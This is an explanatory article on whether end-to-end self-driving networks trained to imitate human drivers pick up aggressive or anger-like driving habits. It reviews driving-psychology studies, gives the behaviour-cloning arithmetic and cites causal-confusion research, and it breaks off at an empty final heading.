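# Aggressive and Emotional Driving Habits That Neural Networks Learn from Human Drivers

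## What does it mean for a driving network to have a hidden aggressive or emotional tendency?

Self-driving software uses data from a car's cameras and other sensors to determine how the car should move. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote much of that software by hand, as rules. In the 2020s several companies began to replace the rules with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program sets the weights using examples, which for driving are mostly recordings of people at the wheel. People speed, follow too closely and drive differently after someone has annoyed them, so a network that copies people could in principle copy these habits too. This could happen whether or not the network feels anything, since "aggressive" and "emotional" here describe how the car moves.

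### From a camera frame to a planned path

Suppose the front camera records a van 40 metres ahead with its brake lights on. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design as a pipeline of modules. A perception module detects the van and estimates its position and speed. A prediction module forecasts where the van will be over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control module converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Some modules may contain neural networks, but they pass each other information a person can read, such as a box around a van, a speed or a path. Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge (a race for driverless vehicles), ran about thirty such modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). If a car with this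 design follows too closely, an engineer can check whether perception misjudged the distance or whether the planner's gap setting is too small.

An end-to-end driving network turns the same frame into a control command or a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, without having to produce a box marked "van" or a distance in metres along the way. The frame enters as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The early layers apply small filters to every patch of the image and respond to edges and textures. Later layers combine those responses over larger areas, and the last ones produce the output. Training adjusts all the layers together to improve that output.

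Tampuu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ball that rolls into the road. In a modular system, engineers must first add "ball" to the list of objects that the system detects, then set different penalties for hitting one on a residential street, where a child may run after it, and on a highway, where hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. An end-to-end network could learn this distinction from examples, along with cues that nobody would think to list, such as the headlights of a hidden car reflecting off other objects at night. This is much of the design's appeal, but it also means that the weights come to reflect whatever in the image predicts the human driver's behaviour, without engineers choosing what that is.

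### Learning by copying, from ALVINN to commercial cars

A policy is the rule that maps what a car has observed to what it does next. In an end-to-end car, the trained network is the policy. Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving used as training examples. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the training program feeds the network a recorded situation, compares the output with what the human did at that moment, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. It repeats this across the recordings. The target is always the driver's action, and the basic procedure includes no assessment of how well the human drove.

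Tampuu and colleagues trace the method to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version, a tiny network, on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on human driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the vehicle back to the centre of the road. The network then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau noticed that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". When all the training roads had the same width, units inside the network became filters for whole roads. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the road's left edge.

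Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to match the steering, after which it could steer at up to 20 miles per hour. The program kept a stock of 200 road scenes and replaced fifteen of them at each step, five chosen at random, so that the driver's occasional steering mistakes would not pile up. This was a sensible guard against occasional mistakes, but it would do little against a habit, because the driver would keep adding new examples of it to the stock.

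NVIDIA's PilotNet brought the approach to ordinary roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving for *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, asking drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise "drive as they usually do". The network computed one steering command from each image. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

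ALVINN and PilotNet controlled only steering, not speed, so neither could have tailgated anyone. PilotNet's engineers also discarded every frame in which the driver was changing lanes or turning, which removed most of the situations where a driver might cut in. A network whose only input is a single image also has no record of what happened ten seconds earlier. These early successes therefore provide very little evidence for or against inherited aggression.

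Commercial systems have moved past those limits. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes a Tesla planner that learned from "millions of examples of what humans have done" and worked alongside hand-written rules. At a demonstration in August 2023, Musk said that version 11 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (InsideEVs). Customers began receiving version 12 for city streets in late January 2024, according to 42how's *End-to-End*, and Fortune (2025) dates the full switch to the end of September 2024. For most of 2024, then, hand-written code still governed Tesla's driving on highways, where speeding and close following largely occur.

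Other firms have taken the same approach. Alex Kendall, who runs the London company Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that his firm has pitched a single end-to-end network since 2017. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal to put Wayve's system in its cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026) describes a mixed design from NVIDIA, in which a classical stack and a learned one each propose a path and another layer selects between them.

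### What counts as aggressive driving

Aggressive driving means taking risks, or taking space from others, to gain time or express anger. Both motives can produce the same manoeuvre. A driver who is late for work may sit close behind a slower car to make it move over, and will stop once the road opens up. A driver who has just been cut off may follow just as closely to punish the offender, and may continue even when it gains nothing or loses time. The first driver is responding to the prospect of getting ahead, and the second to something that has already happened. Ten seconds of video could look identical in both cases, and a network trained on it receives the movement and some of the circumstances, but not the motive.

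Traffic engineers have measures for the movement. The most useful one for tailgating is time headway, the distance *d* to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed *v*:

time headway = *d* / *v*

A car 20 m behind another at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has a headway of 20 / 30 = 0.67 seconds. Driving manuals commonly advise about two seconds, or 60 m at that speed.

Time to collision divides the same distance by the closing speed, that is, by how much faster one is going than the vehicle ahead:

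time to collision = *d* / (*v* − *v*<sub>ahead</sub>)

A car doing 30 m/s and following 20 m behind another has a headway of 0.67 seconds. If the car in front is doing 25 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s and the time to collision is 4 seconds. If both cars are doing 30 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is undefined. A driver can therefore tailgate at matched speed for an hour, and only the headway will show it. Conversely, a car doing 30 m/s that is 100 m behind one doing 5 m/s has an unremarkable headway of 3.3 seconds but a time to collision of only 4 seconds.

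Jerk is the rate at which acceleration *a* changes over time *t*:

jerk = d*a* / d*t*

Going from no braking to braking at 4 m/s² in half a second produces a jerk of 8 m/s³ in magnitude, and spreading the same change over two seconds reduces it to 2 m/s³. Using the pedals abruptly raises jerk, but so does an emergency stop for a child, and a practised tailgater can drive very smoothly. Judging whether a stretch of driving is aggressive therefore requires several measures, interpreted in light of the situation, and none of them measures anger.

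### "Emotional" as dependence on recent events

An emotional tendency is a change in driving after provocation, delay or a similar event that resembles the effect of an emotion on a human driver. It can be described without mentioning feeling, by comparing two drives that reach the same situation, with the same road, surrounding traffic and speed. In one drive, the preceding seconds or minutes were calm. In the other, a car cut in sharply and then left at an exit. If the network follows the next vehicle at a headway of 1.8 seconds after the calm stretch but 0.9 seconds after the cut-in, its driving depends on what happened earlier and changes as an angry person's would. A network that keeps a headway of 0.9 seconds in both drives is more aggressive overall but has no emotional tendency.

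Good driving often depends on what happened earlier. A car that swerved five seconds ago may swerve again, so it makes sense to give it more room. A network's behaviour is suspicious when it reduces its safety margins after an event that no longer affects the present danger. Even then, the cause may not be anger learned from human drivers. Cut-ins happen more in dense traffic, where people follow more closely, and a network could learn that association without any angry driver in its training data. The functional definition identifies only the behaviour, and finding the cause takes further work.

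The network's memory limits how long such a tendency could last. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe current large driving networks as reasoning over multiple seconds of driving history, whereas a person can stay angry for a whole journey. If a network has a five-second window and no other memory, a cut-in cannot affect its driving after those five seconds unless some trace remains, such as the car's own raised speed.

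Two other lines of research also connect emotion with driving. One builds systems that recognise what people in the car feel, such as stress or fatigue, from faces or physiological signals. The other builds emotion into the driving system on purpose. In *E3AD*, Tang, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates a passenger's emotional state from the wording of a command ("stop here" against "stop here now!") and uses it to plan the path. In both, the designers added the emotion themselves and can identify where it enters the system.

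### Three senses of "hidden"

A habit may be hidden in the sense that nobody specified it. In a hand-written planner, an engineer sets the following distance, and a colleague can look it up. An end-to-end network learns it from recordings of human driving. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, considers this a strength. In a 2025 post that the blogger qwagrox quotes, he wrote that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that it is easier to learn them from data. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his examples, which are benign, such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. But if the recordings contain impatience, the network can learn that too. An unspecified habit can still be easy to see, and a passenger might notice a headway of 0.67 seconds within a minute.

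A habit may also be invisible in ordinary tests. When NVIDIA's engineers tested PilotNet in simulation, they counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane, and subtracted six seconds of autonomous driving for each. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave a score of 90%. The score ignored the distance to other cars, which was reasonable for a network that only kept its lane, but a network that also controls speed could tailgate without lowering its score. Emotional tendencies are harder to detect than constant ones, because even a test that measures headway can miss them if none of its scenarios includes a provocation.

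A habit can also be hidden because nobody can read it in the network's weights, none of which is labelled "following distance". PilotNet was small, with about 250,000 weights, but Bojarski and colleagues still could not cleanly separate the parts that extracted features from the image from the parts that steered. In a follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) could highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the steering, but this falls short of identifying a habit. Tampuu and colleagues warn that with so few intermediate outputs it can be "difficult or even impossible to figure out why the model misbehaves".

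A habit can be hidden in some of these senses but not others. If an end-to-end car tailgated constantly, nobody would have specified the habit or be able to read it from the network, but anyone who logged headway would see it. If the car instead halved its headway for a few seconds after another car cut in, the habit could be hidden in all three senses. The term "hidden tendency" is best kept for a learned habit that nobody specified and that ordinary tests or inspection do not show.

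Whether real networks have such tendencies is a separate question. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that imitation tends to reproduce "human-style biases", but they infer this from what the training rewards and do not measure it. They also say the first phase of training uses a curated set of good driving. If the curation is thorough, the data may contain little aggression to copy.

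## Do recordings of human driving carry traces of aggression and anger?

A network can learn an aggressive habit from recordings only if the habit shows in what the car records: video of the road, speed, steering, pedal use and the distance to other vehicles. Psychologists and traffic researchers have looked for signs of aggression and anger in such data for years, mostly to prevent crashes. They have found that aggressive and angry people drive differently on average, though the differences are often small.

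### How often people drive aggressively

In a 2016 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research body, nearly 80% of drivers had expressed anger, aggression or road rage at least once in the previous year, according to *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). *Situational (state) anger and driving* (Abdu, Shinar and Meiran, 2012) cites an older Gallup survey of 13,673 drivers, in which 66% of the American participants said that someone had driven aggressively towards them in the past year.

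These surveys report how many people drive aggressively or angrily, but the makeup of a training set depends on how much time they spend doing so. Suppose someone drives 300 hours a year and loses their temper once a month, for two minutes each time. They would be angry for 24 minutes a year, or about 0.13% of their driving. At this hypothetical rate, PilotNet's 72 hours of recordings would have included about six minutes of angry driving, and a fleet's million hours would include more than 1,300 hours of it. A habitual tailgater adds aggressive driving to the data on every trip without ever being angry. Habitual aggression may therefore make up much more of a dataset than outbursts do, but a yearly survey cannot establish the proportions.

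Surveys also depend on drivers noticing their own mood. *Am I Really Angry?* (2023), a simulator study, put 30 participants into groups with low, medium and high anger. The mildly angry drivers did not recognise their anger but still sped.

Some evidence suggests that emotional driving appears in ordinary recordings. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of naturalistic data, collected from instrumented cars in everyday use, which found that drivers in elevated emotional states had 9.8 times the normal crash risk. That category includes sadness, crying and agitation as well as anger, so the figure is not specific to anger.

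### The difference in speed and errors

The broadest evidence comes from *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance*, a University of Warwick review by Su, Woodman and colleagues (2023). They screened 2,412 publications and kept 31 reports, which described 34 studies with 1,731 participants in total. Of these studies, 22 measured speed, 17 measured how well drivers held their lane, and 12 counted driving errors.

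The researchers then ran a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into one estimate, usually an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. It included only some of the 34 studies. For speed, they pooled eight studies with 639 participants and found that aggressive drivers went 5.32 km/h faster than the control group (95% confidence interval: 3.27 to 7.37 km/h). For errors, they pooled five studies with only 136 participants.

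The "2.51 times more driving errors" in the abstract, with an interval of 1.32 to 3.71, probably means 2.51 additional errors per driver, as the science magazine Cosmos reported, not a ratio. The interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, as intervals for a difference usually do, while the interval for a ratio normally stretches further upwards. The number of additional errors depends on how long and difficult the drives were. According to Cosmos, the errors also included exceeding the speed limit, so the two results partly measure the same thing.

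These figures also don't describe the effect of anger alone. Dinerstein reports in *How Road Rage Affects Your Driving* that the researchers defined aggressive driving as any driving that intentionally endangers others, whether out of anger or frustration or "as a calculated means to an end".

A difference of 5 km/h would be hard to see in any one recording. A driver travelling at 100 km/h, 50 m behind another car, has a time headway of 1.80 seconds. Driving 5.32 km/h faster at the same distance reduces it to 1.71 seconds, and calm drivers differ from one another by more than that. An analyst with thousands of hours of recorded driving could still detect the shift, and in principle a network could too.

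### What anger changes in a simulator

To isolate the effect of anger, researchers have to make people angry and compare their driving with calm driving, preferably by the same people. Abdu and colleagues recruited sixteen male students aged 22 to 27 but lost one student's results to a computer failure. The other fifteen each drove the same 12.33 km city route twice in a simulator, one to three days apart, with instructions to hold 50 km/h. Before one drive, each student spent ten minutes reliving and writing about an event that had made him so angry that he "wanted to explode". Before the other, he did the same with an event that had left him indifferent. Half the participants started with the angry session.

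At five of the route's seventeen junctions, the light turned yellow when the car was about 50 m away. At 50 km/h, that left 3.6 seconds, so the driver could either brake or go through. The students crossed on yellow an average of 0.60 times per drive when angry and 0.07 times when calm, or nine times versus once, with 75 opportunities in each condition. The paper's text states that angry drivers crossed most of the yellow lights, but this is inconsistent with its table. Average speed was 46.60 km/h when angry and 45.93 km/h when calm, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

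The route also contained emergencies, in which a parked car pulled out or a pedestrian stepped into the road. Anger made no significant difference in these, and Abdu and colleagues conclude that it increased risk-taking without necessarily harming skill. The evidence for intact skill is weak, because the students hit most of the pedestrians even when calm, which made any loss of skill hard to detect. They hit an average of 3.73 out of five when calm and 3.27 when angry. Students who did the angry drive first hit an average of 4.43 during it, while those who did it second hit 2.25, perhaps because anger takes up attention that an unfamiliar route demands.

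Tailgating matters more for a driving network than yellow lights do, because cars spend much of their time following other cars. In *Situational driving anger, driving performance and allocation of visual attention*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues had 24 drivers, half of them novices, complete one drive in a neutral mood and a similar one after watching a five-minute traffic video chosen to anger them. When angry, the drivers tended to go faster and follow the vehicle ahead more closely. In *A Driving Simulator Study of Young Driver's Behavior under Angry Emotion*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) also used videos to induce emotion in twelve young drivers and checked it against heart recordings. Anger changed how long the drivers took on straight sections and how much their steering varied in curves.

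The anger in these experiments is a poor substitute for anger on the road. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students in Abdu and colleagues' experiment rated their anger at 1.33 before the writing exercise and 3.93 after it. By the end of the 18-minute drive it had dropped to 2.07, not far above the 1.53 they reported after the calm drive. Someone who has just braked hard for a car that cut in may be much angrier, so the experiments could understate the effect. They could also overstate it, because a crash in a simulator hurts no one, and a person who has just written about his rage for ten minutes can guess what the experimenter expects.

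Abdu and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Mesken and others in which people rated their emotions aloud while driving in traffic on real roads. Those who reported anger drove faster and broke the speed limit more often, but only where the limit was above 100 km/h. The study could not show whether anger made people drive faster, driving faster made them angry, or a quick-tempered personality led to both.

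Speed is the most consistent trace of aggression and anger in this research, though some results don't show it. *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving* used drivers' own reports and found that anger at provoking situations correlated with speeding but not with the number of accidents. The way drivers expressed their anger was more closely related to danger. Some forms of expression, such as shouting or gesturing, leave no trace in the car's movement, so they would be missing from the road video and vehicle motion that a network learns from.

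### How long the effect lasts

A network can copy an emotional tendency only if the recordings show a provocation and then a change in driving. In *Determinants of Emotional Experiences in Traffic Situations and Their Impact on Driving*, Roidl (2013) looked for such changes in a simulator study of 79 drivers with an average age of 23.5. The study used four traffic situations designed to produce different emotions. They varied in whether another driver was to blame and whether the event threatened the person's progress or safety. Drivers who felt angry accelerated harder and drove faster for two kilometres after the event. Those who felt anxiety or contempt did the same to a lesser degree. Frightened drivers at first braked harder and drove more slowly.

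Leuphana University's *Fear and Anger induce drivers to speed*, an account of the published study, describes drivers who slowed briefly after a near-collision and then sped up over the next kilometres, often beyond the limit. Drivers who had been stuck behind a slow car pressed the accelerator harder for a couple of minutes once they were past it.

Driving two kilometres takes 72 seconds at 100 km/h and 144 seconds at 50 km/h. A full recording of the trip would show the driver following a slow car and then speeding, but a training example a few seconds long might show only the speeding, without the several minutes spent behind the slow car.

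Anger can also carry over from one drive to the next. In *Drivers Display Anger-Congruent Attention to Potential Traffic Hazards* (2012), drivers provoked during one simulated drive stayed angrier than a control group throughout a second, neutral one. They looked only briefly at less obvious hazards and took longer to correct their course when a collision threatened. This is at odds with the idea that anger leaves skill intact. It also means that a recording of an uneventful trip may contain the effects of something that happened before the recording began.

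Such results do not prove that anger caused the change in driving. A driver held up by a slow car may accelerate simply to make up lost time. Some of what looks like a reaction to the slow car may also be how that person usually drives. In two further simulator experiments, with 74 and 80 participants, Roidl found that being male, inexperienced, highly motivated to drive or prone to anger could worsen driving both directly and by making the person angrier.

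Waiting at a junction could produce a similar pattern without anyone provoking the driver. A driver who wants to turn across oncoming traffic might let several six-second gaps go by, then take a four-second gap after a minute. If many people did this, recordings would show drivers accepting shorter gaps after longer waits, and a network whose input showed how long the car had been standing could learn to do the same. The driver may have become impatient, or she may have worked out that she won't get a longer gap, in which case taking the shorter one is a reasoned choice, even if it is riskier.

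Pooled recordings could hide a habit of accepting shorter gaps in traffic after a longer wait, even if every driver had it. Bold drivers take an early gap and leave, so the drivers still waiting after a minute are mostly the cautious ones. The average accepted gap could then grow with waiting time even though each driver becomes less patient. To measure the habit, a researcher has to follow the same driver over time and record the gaps she refused as well as the one she took.

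### Can emotion be read from motion alone?

If software could infer a driver's emotion from the car's movements, a company could search its recordings for angry driving without asking anyone how they felt. The model in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) appears to come close to this. It calculates emotion on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger is unpleasant with high arousal, and calm is pleasant with low arousal.

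The model is based on active inference, a theory in which an organism chooses actions that bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty about the world. A simulated driver observes the traffic, updates its estimate of where the other vehicles are, and generates several possible plans for steering and acceleration. It predicts and scores the outcome of each plan, with collisions scoring badly. To imitate human reaction time, it keeps its current plan until the accumulated evidence against that plan passes a threshold.

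Schumann and colleagues compute the emotions from these internal predictions. Valence is the difference between how good the outlook is now and how good the driver's recent plans had led it to expect:

valence = actual value − expected value

Both terms cover the present moment and the predicted next few seconds, and the expected value is an average over the five previous plans. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane, the outlook becomes worse than expected, so valence turns negative.

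Arousal depends on the predicted probability of a collision, *p*:

arousal ∝ −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The expression in brackets, with its minus sign, measures uncertainty. It equals 0.056 when *p* is 1%, 0.693 when *p* is 50%, and 0.056 again when *p* is 99%, so the simulated driver is most aroused when the chance of a crash is 50%.

The researchers ran the model 128 times in each of two simulated scenarios. In one, an oncoming car either stayed in its lane or swerved into the simulated driver's path. In the other, a car on a side road either gave way at a junction or drove on. When the other car broke the rules, valence fell and arousal rose, which corresponds to anger on the two scales, and the simulated driver returned to a relaxed state after avoiding a collision. In the runs that ended in a crash, arousal dropped just before impact because the outcome was no longer uncertain.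 Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that a real person would probably still be highly aroused, because they wouldn't know how bad the injuries would be.

No angry people took part in the study, and the researchers state that they have not compared the model's output with human data. Their validation is a qualitative match with earlier studies in which drivers reacted angrily to rule-breaking. They also describe the emotions as inferred from "kinematic observations alone", which is true of a simulated driver whose preferences and predictions are available to the program. A recording of a real driver contains neither, so an analyst applying the model to one would have to assume that the person wanted and expected the same things as the simulated driver.

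Another obstacle to using the model on training data is that it calculates how traffic affects emotion but not how emotion affects driving. It could identify moments likely to annoy a driver, such as another car failing to give way, but not whether the driver took the annoyance out on the next car. It also compares the present only with short-term expectations, so it would rate a driver stuck in a steady traffic jam as roughly neutral even if the delay had upset her. Yet long delays are one of the more likely sources of impatient driving.

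Experiments with human drivers give reason to doubt that a car's motion alone could identify anger. Roidl found similar driving after anger, contempt and anxiety, so a burst of speed would not reveal which of them a driver felt. Emotions can also have causes unrelated to traffic. Du and colleagues showed film clips to 32 students in a simulated automated car and then asked them to take over the driving. Participants in a more pleasant mood took over more smoothly, with lower peak acceleration and jerk. Someone with only the road video and vehicle data could have seen the difference in smoothness but could not have traced it to the films.

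### What the recording leaves out

The psychologist David Shinar calls the hurried driver's state "cold" and the angry driver's "hot". *Introducing a Multivariate Model for Predicting Driving Performance* (Roidl, Siebert and colleagues, 2013) points out that people in either state may tailgate, run red lights or cut others off.

Skilled driving can also look like angry or hurried driving in a recording. For example, a driver might follow a tractor for three minutes, overtake at the first opportunity and reach 110 km/h where the limit is 90. The speed, steering and video could be almost identical whether the driver was late for a train, furious with the farmer, or a trained police driver who judged the gap precisely.

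An analyst could sometimes narrow this down by comparing the driver with herself, as in the simulator experiments. If she keeps to the limit on other days and speeds only after a delay, the delay is a plausible cause, although it would still be hard to tell whether she was angry or just in a hurry. This comparison requires long recordings that identify the driver. A short clip from an anonymous driver would show only that the car was doing 110 km/h and, if the clip began early enough, that it had just passed a tractor.

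## How does copying pass a driver's habits to a network?

If a recorded driver overtakes a tractor at 110 km/h, behaviour cloning trains the network to do the same, whether the driver was late, furious or highly trained. Real datasets record many people who drive differently, so the network receives conflicting corrections for similar situations. The habits it keeps depend on how the training and the network's output resolve those conflicts.

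### What the training program optimises

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as a sum over all recorded moments *i*:

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ( π(*o*<sub>i</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>; θ), *a*<sub>i</sub> )

Here *o* is what the sensors recorded, *c* is a navigation command such as "take the next right", and *a* is what the driver did. The policy π is the network, θ is its weights, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between the network's output and the driver's action. Nothing in the sum refers to speed limits or safe distances. If a driver ran a red light, a network that also runs it receives a smaller penalty at that moment than one that stops.

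Some networks output a probability for each possible action instead of a single action. In that case training maximises the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what the driver really did, a form that Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*:

maximise Σ<sub>i</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *o*<sub>i</sub>)

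A simple case shows where this leads. Suppose the same stop sign appears in the data many times. A fraction *p* of drivers roll through it, and the network gives rolling the probability *q*. The network's average score is then

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The score is highest where its slope is zero, which requires *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). This holds only when *q* = *p*, so the best-scoring network has the same probability of rolling as the drivers. A network that obeyed the law more often than its drivers would score worse.

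The same argument covers a mixture of driving styles. Let *s* be the situation, *a* the action and *z* the driver's style, which the recording does not state. The probability of an action across all the drivers is

*p*(*a* | *s*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *p*(*z* | *s*) *p*(*a* | *s*, *z*)

The overall probability of an action in a given situation is the sum of contributions from each driving style. Each contribution is how likely the style is in that situation, multiplied by how likely that style makes the action. With enough data and a large enough network, cloning reproduces this overall probability, so each style in the data contributes in proportion to how often it occurs. The network may do this without representing the style, *z*, as a separate quantity.

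Li, Song and Ermon (2017) start from nearly the same formula in *InfoGAIL*. They assume that a hidden variable selects one of several expert policies for each demonstration, and they note that even one person may act differently in the same situation on different occasions. The hidden variable could therefore stand for a mood as well as a person.

### One stop sign, four ways to choose a speed

Designers have several ways to turn a list of probabilities into the single speed a car needs. Suppose that 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop at a stop sign (a figure from public discussion of Tesla's software) and that the rest roll through at 4 mph (a simplifying assumption).

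If the penalty ℓ is the squared difference between the network's speed and the driver's, the best single answer is the average:

0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 4 = 3.98 mph

The network would choose 3.98 mph every time, although no driver in the data did. If the penalty is the absolute difference, which Codevilla and colleagues used, the best answer is the median, 4 mph. A network that outputs probabilities can take the most likely action, which is also 4 mph, or draw an action at random according to those probabilities, in which case it will stop once in 200 visits on average.

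The result is different when only a minority of drivers have a habit. For example, 20% of drivers might follow at a headway of 0.7 seconds and 80% at 1.8 seconds.

| How the car gets a single action | Stop sign: 99.5% roll at 4 mph | Following: 20% keep 0.7 s, 80% keep 1.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Average (squared error) | 3.98 mph every time | 1.58 s every time |
| Median (absolute error) | 4 mph every time | 1.8 s every time |
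| Most likely action | 4 mph every time | 1.8 s every time |
| Random draw | Full stop once in 200 | 0.7 s once in 5 |

All four methods pass on the habit of rolling through the stop sign, which 99.5% of drivers have, and three of them make the network do it every time. Only the random draw passes on tailgating unchanged. Averaging dilutes it, and the other two methods remove it. By this arithmetic, habits that nearly all drivers share are much more likely to pass to a network than outbursts of rage, which take up a small part of anyone's driving.

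The arithmetic treats every moment of following as the same situation, however, and the mixture formula allows the share of each style to depend on *s*. Suppose that aggressive drivers spend 60% of their following time at a headway below one second and the others 3%. If aggressive drivers make up a fifth of the data, they account for

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 83%

of the recorded moments with such a short headway. A network that ends up 0.9 seconds behind another car, perhaps because that car has just merged, is now in a situation where most of its examples come from people who were content to stay there. The minority habit has become the majority habit for that situation, and taking the most likely action no longer removes it.

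This would make the network more aggressive after a cut-in, but it isn't an emotional tendency in the sense used for the paired drives described earlier, because two cars at the same short headway would behave alike whatever had happened before. The network needs a memory for past events to affect its driving apart from their effect on headway.

### How memory could produce something like a temper

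With a memory, the network's output depends on the recent history *h* as well as on the present situation:

*p*(*a* | *s*, *h*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *p*(*z* | *s*, *h*) *p*(*a* | *s*, *z*)

A network can most simply learn an emotional tendency when the driving history it sees includes a provocation. If people in the recordings follow more closely after someone cuts in on them, and the cut-in falls within the network's memory, then cloning trains the network to follow more closely too. It would copy this reaction the same way it copies stopping for a red light.

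History can also affect the output by revealing what sort of driver made the recording. Suppose that 20% of the demonstrations are aggressive, and that the network observes something three times likelier in an aggressive demonstration than in a calm one, such as a burst of acceleration into a shrinking gap. The odds of aggression start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each independent observation of this kind multiplies them by three. After three observations they are

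0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

which corresponds to a probability of 6.75 / 7.75, or 87%. After one observation the probability is 43%, and after two it is 69%. With the headways used above, a network trained on squared error would shorten its headway from 1.58 seconds to 0.84 seconds over those three observations.

A driver who has squeezed into three gaps will probably squeeze into a fourth, so it is sound to predict a recorded person's next action from their past ones. This is no longer sound when the network drives, because the actions in its history are then its own and carry no information about any human driver.

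*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize, because in the recordings it always does. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it can only pick at random, but it then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize. The paper calls this a self-delusion.

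They also give the correction. Let *z* be the hidden cause, *a* the action and *o* what follows from it. Treating the action as evidence gives

*p*(*z* | *a*, *o*) ∝ *p*(*z*) *p*(*a* | *z*) *p*(*o* | *z*, *a*)

whereas treating it as the model's own choice, written do(*a*), gives

*p*(*z* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *p*(*z*) *p*(*o* | *z*, *a*)

The factor *p*(*a* | *z*) has gone. In the driving example, that factor is what multiplied the odds by three.

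Ortega and colleagues tried both formulas on a gambling problem with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A simulated expert, who knew which machine was best, chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Their model then played 20 rounds without being told which was best. When it counted its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they print. When it didn't, it found the best machine in all three. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this lock-in occurs, but they clearly show it happening.

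The following example carries this over to a car. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. At each opportunity, an aggressive driver closes up on the car ahead with probability 0.6 and a calm one with probability 0.2. A network that has learned this mixture perfectly and draws its actions at random will close up at the first opportunity with probability

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%

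About one drive in twenty will begin with three such moves in a row by chance. The odds are then the same 87%, and the probability of a fourth has risen from 28% to 55%. During the drive, the network tends to settle into one style or the other. Over many drives, it settles into aggression a fifth of the time, which is the share of aggressive demonstrations it started with. So lock-in on its own would concentrate aggression in particular drives without increasing the total, and a passenger would find the car either calm or pushy for the whole journey.

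Other road users could change these proportions. If three cars in a row merge closely in front, they add three short headways to the network's history, which may then resemble a tailgater's. More than a fifth of drives in dense traffic could then turn aggressive. The car would seem to have lost patience, even if none of the drivers in the data had done so.

An episode of aggressive driving set off by a cut-in could last longer than the few seconds that current systems hold in memory. A system with a five-second memory loses the cut-in after five seconds, but by then the network may have made aggressive moves of its own, and having these in memory could prolong the episode.

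The effect might be weak in practice. Successive video frames are far from independent, so three frames of the same short gap give little more evidence than one, and a well-trained network would learn to discount the repetition. The camera also shows the other car merging, so the network may learn that a gap shortened by someone else is no sign of an aggressive driver. Ortega and colleagues say that the error is small whenever the observations alone reveal the hidden cause. This applies to much of driving, since the camera shows the colour of the light and the course of the lane, but less to temper, which the view of the road hardly reveals.

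Ortega and colleagues name "emotional state" as a possible hidden cause in a passage about people who write text for language models. They mention driving only as an example of recorded expertise and ran no driving experiment. They also regard the problem as unsolved for a fixed set of recordings. Their remedy requires an expert to say what he would do after each action the network takes, but a recording shows only what he did after his own actions.

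### Copying the previous action

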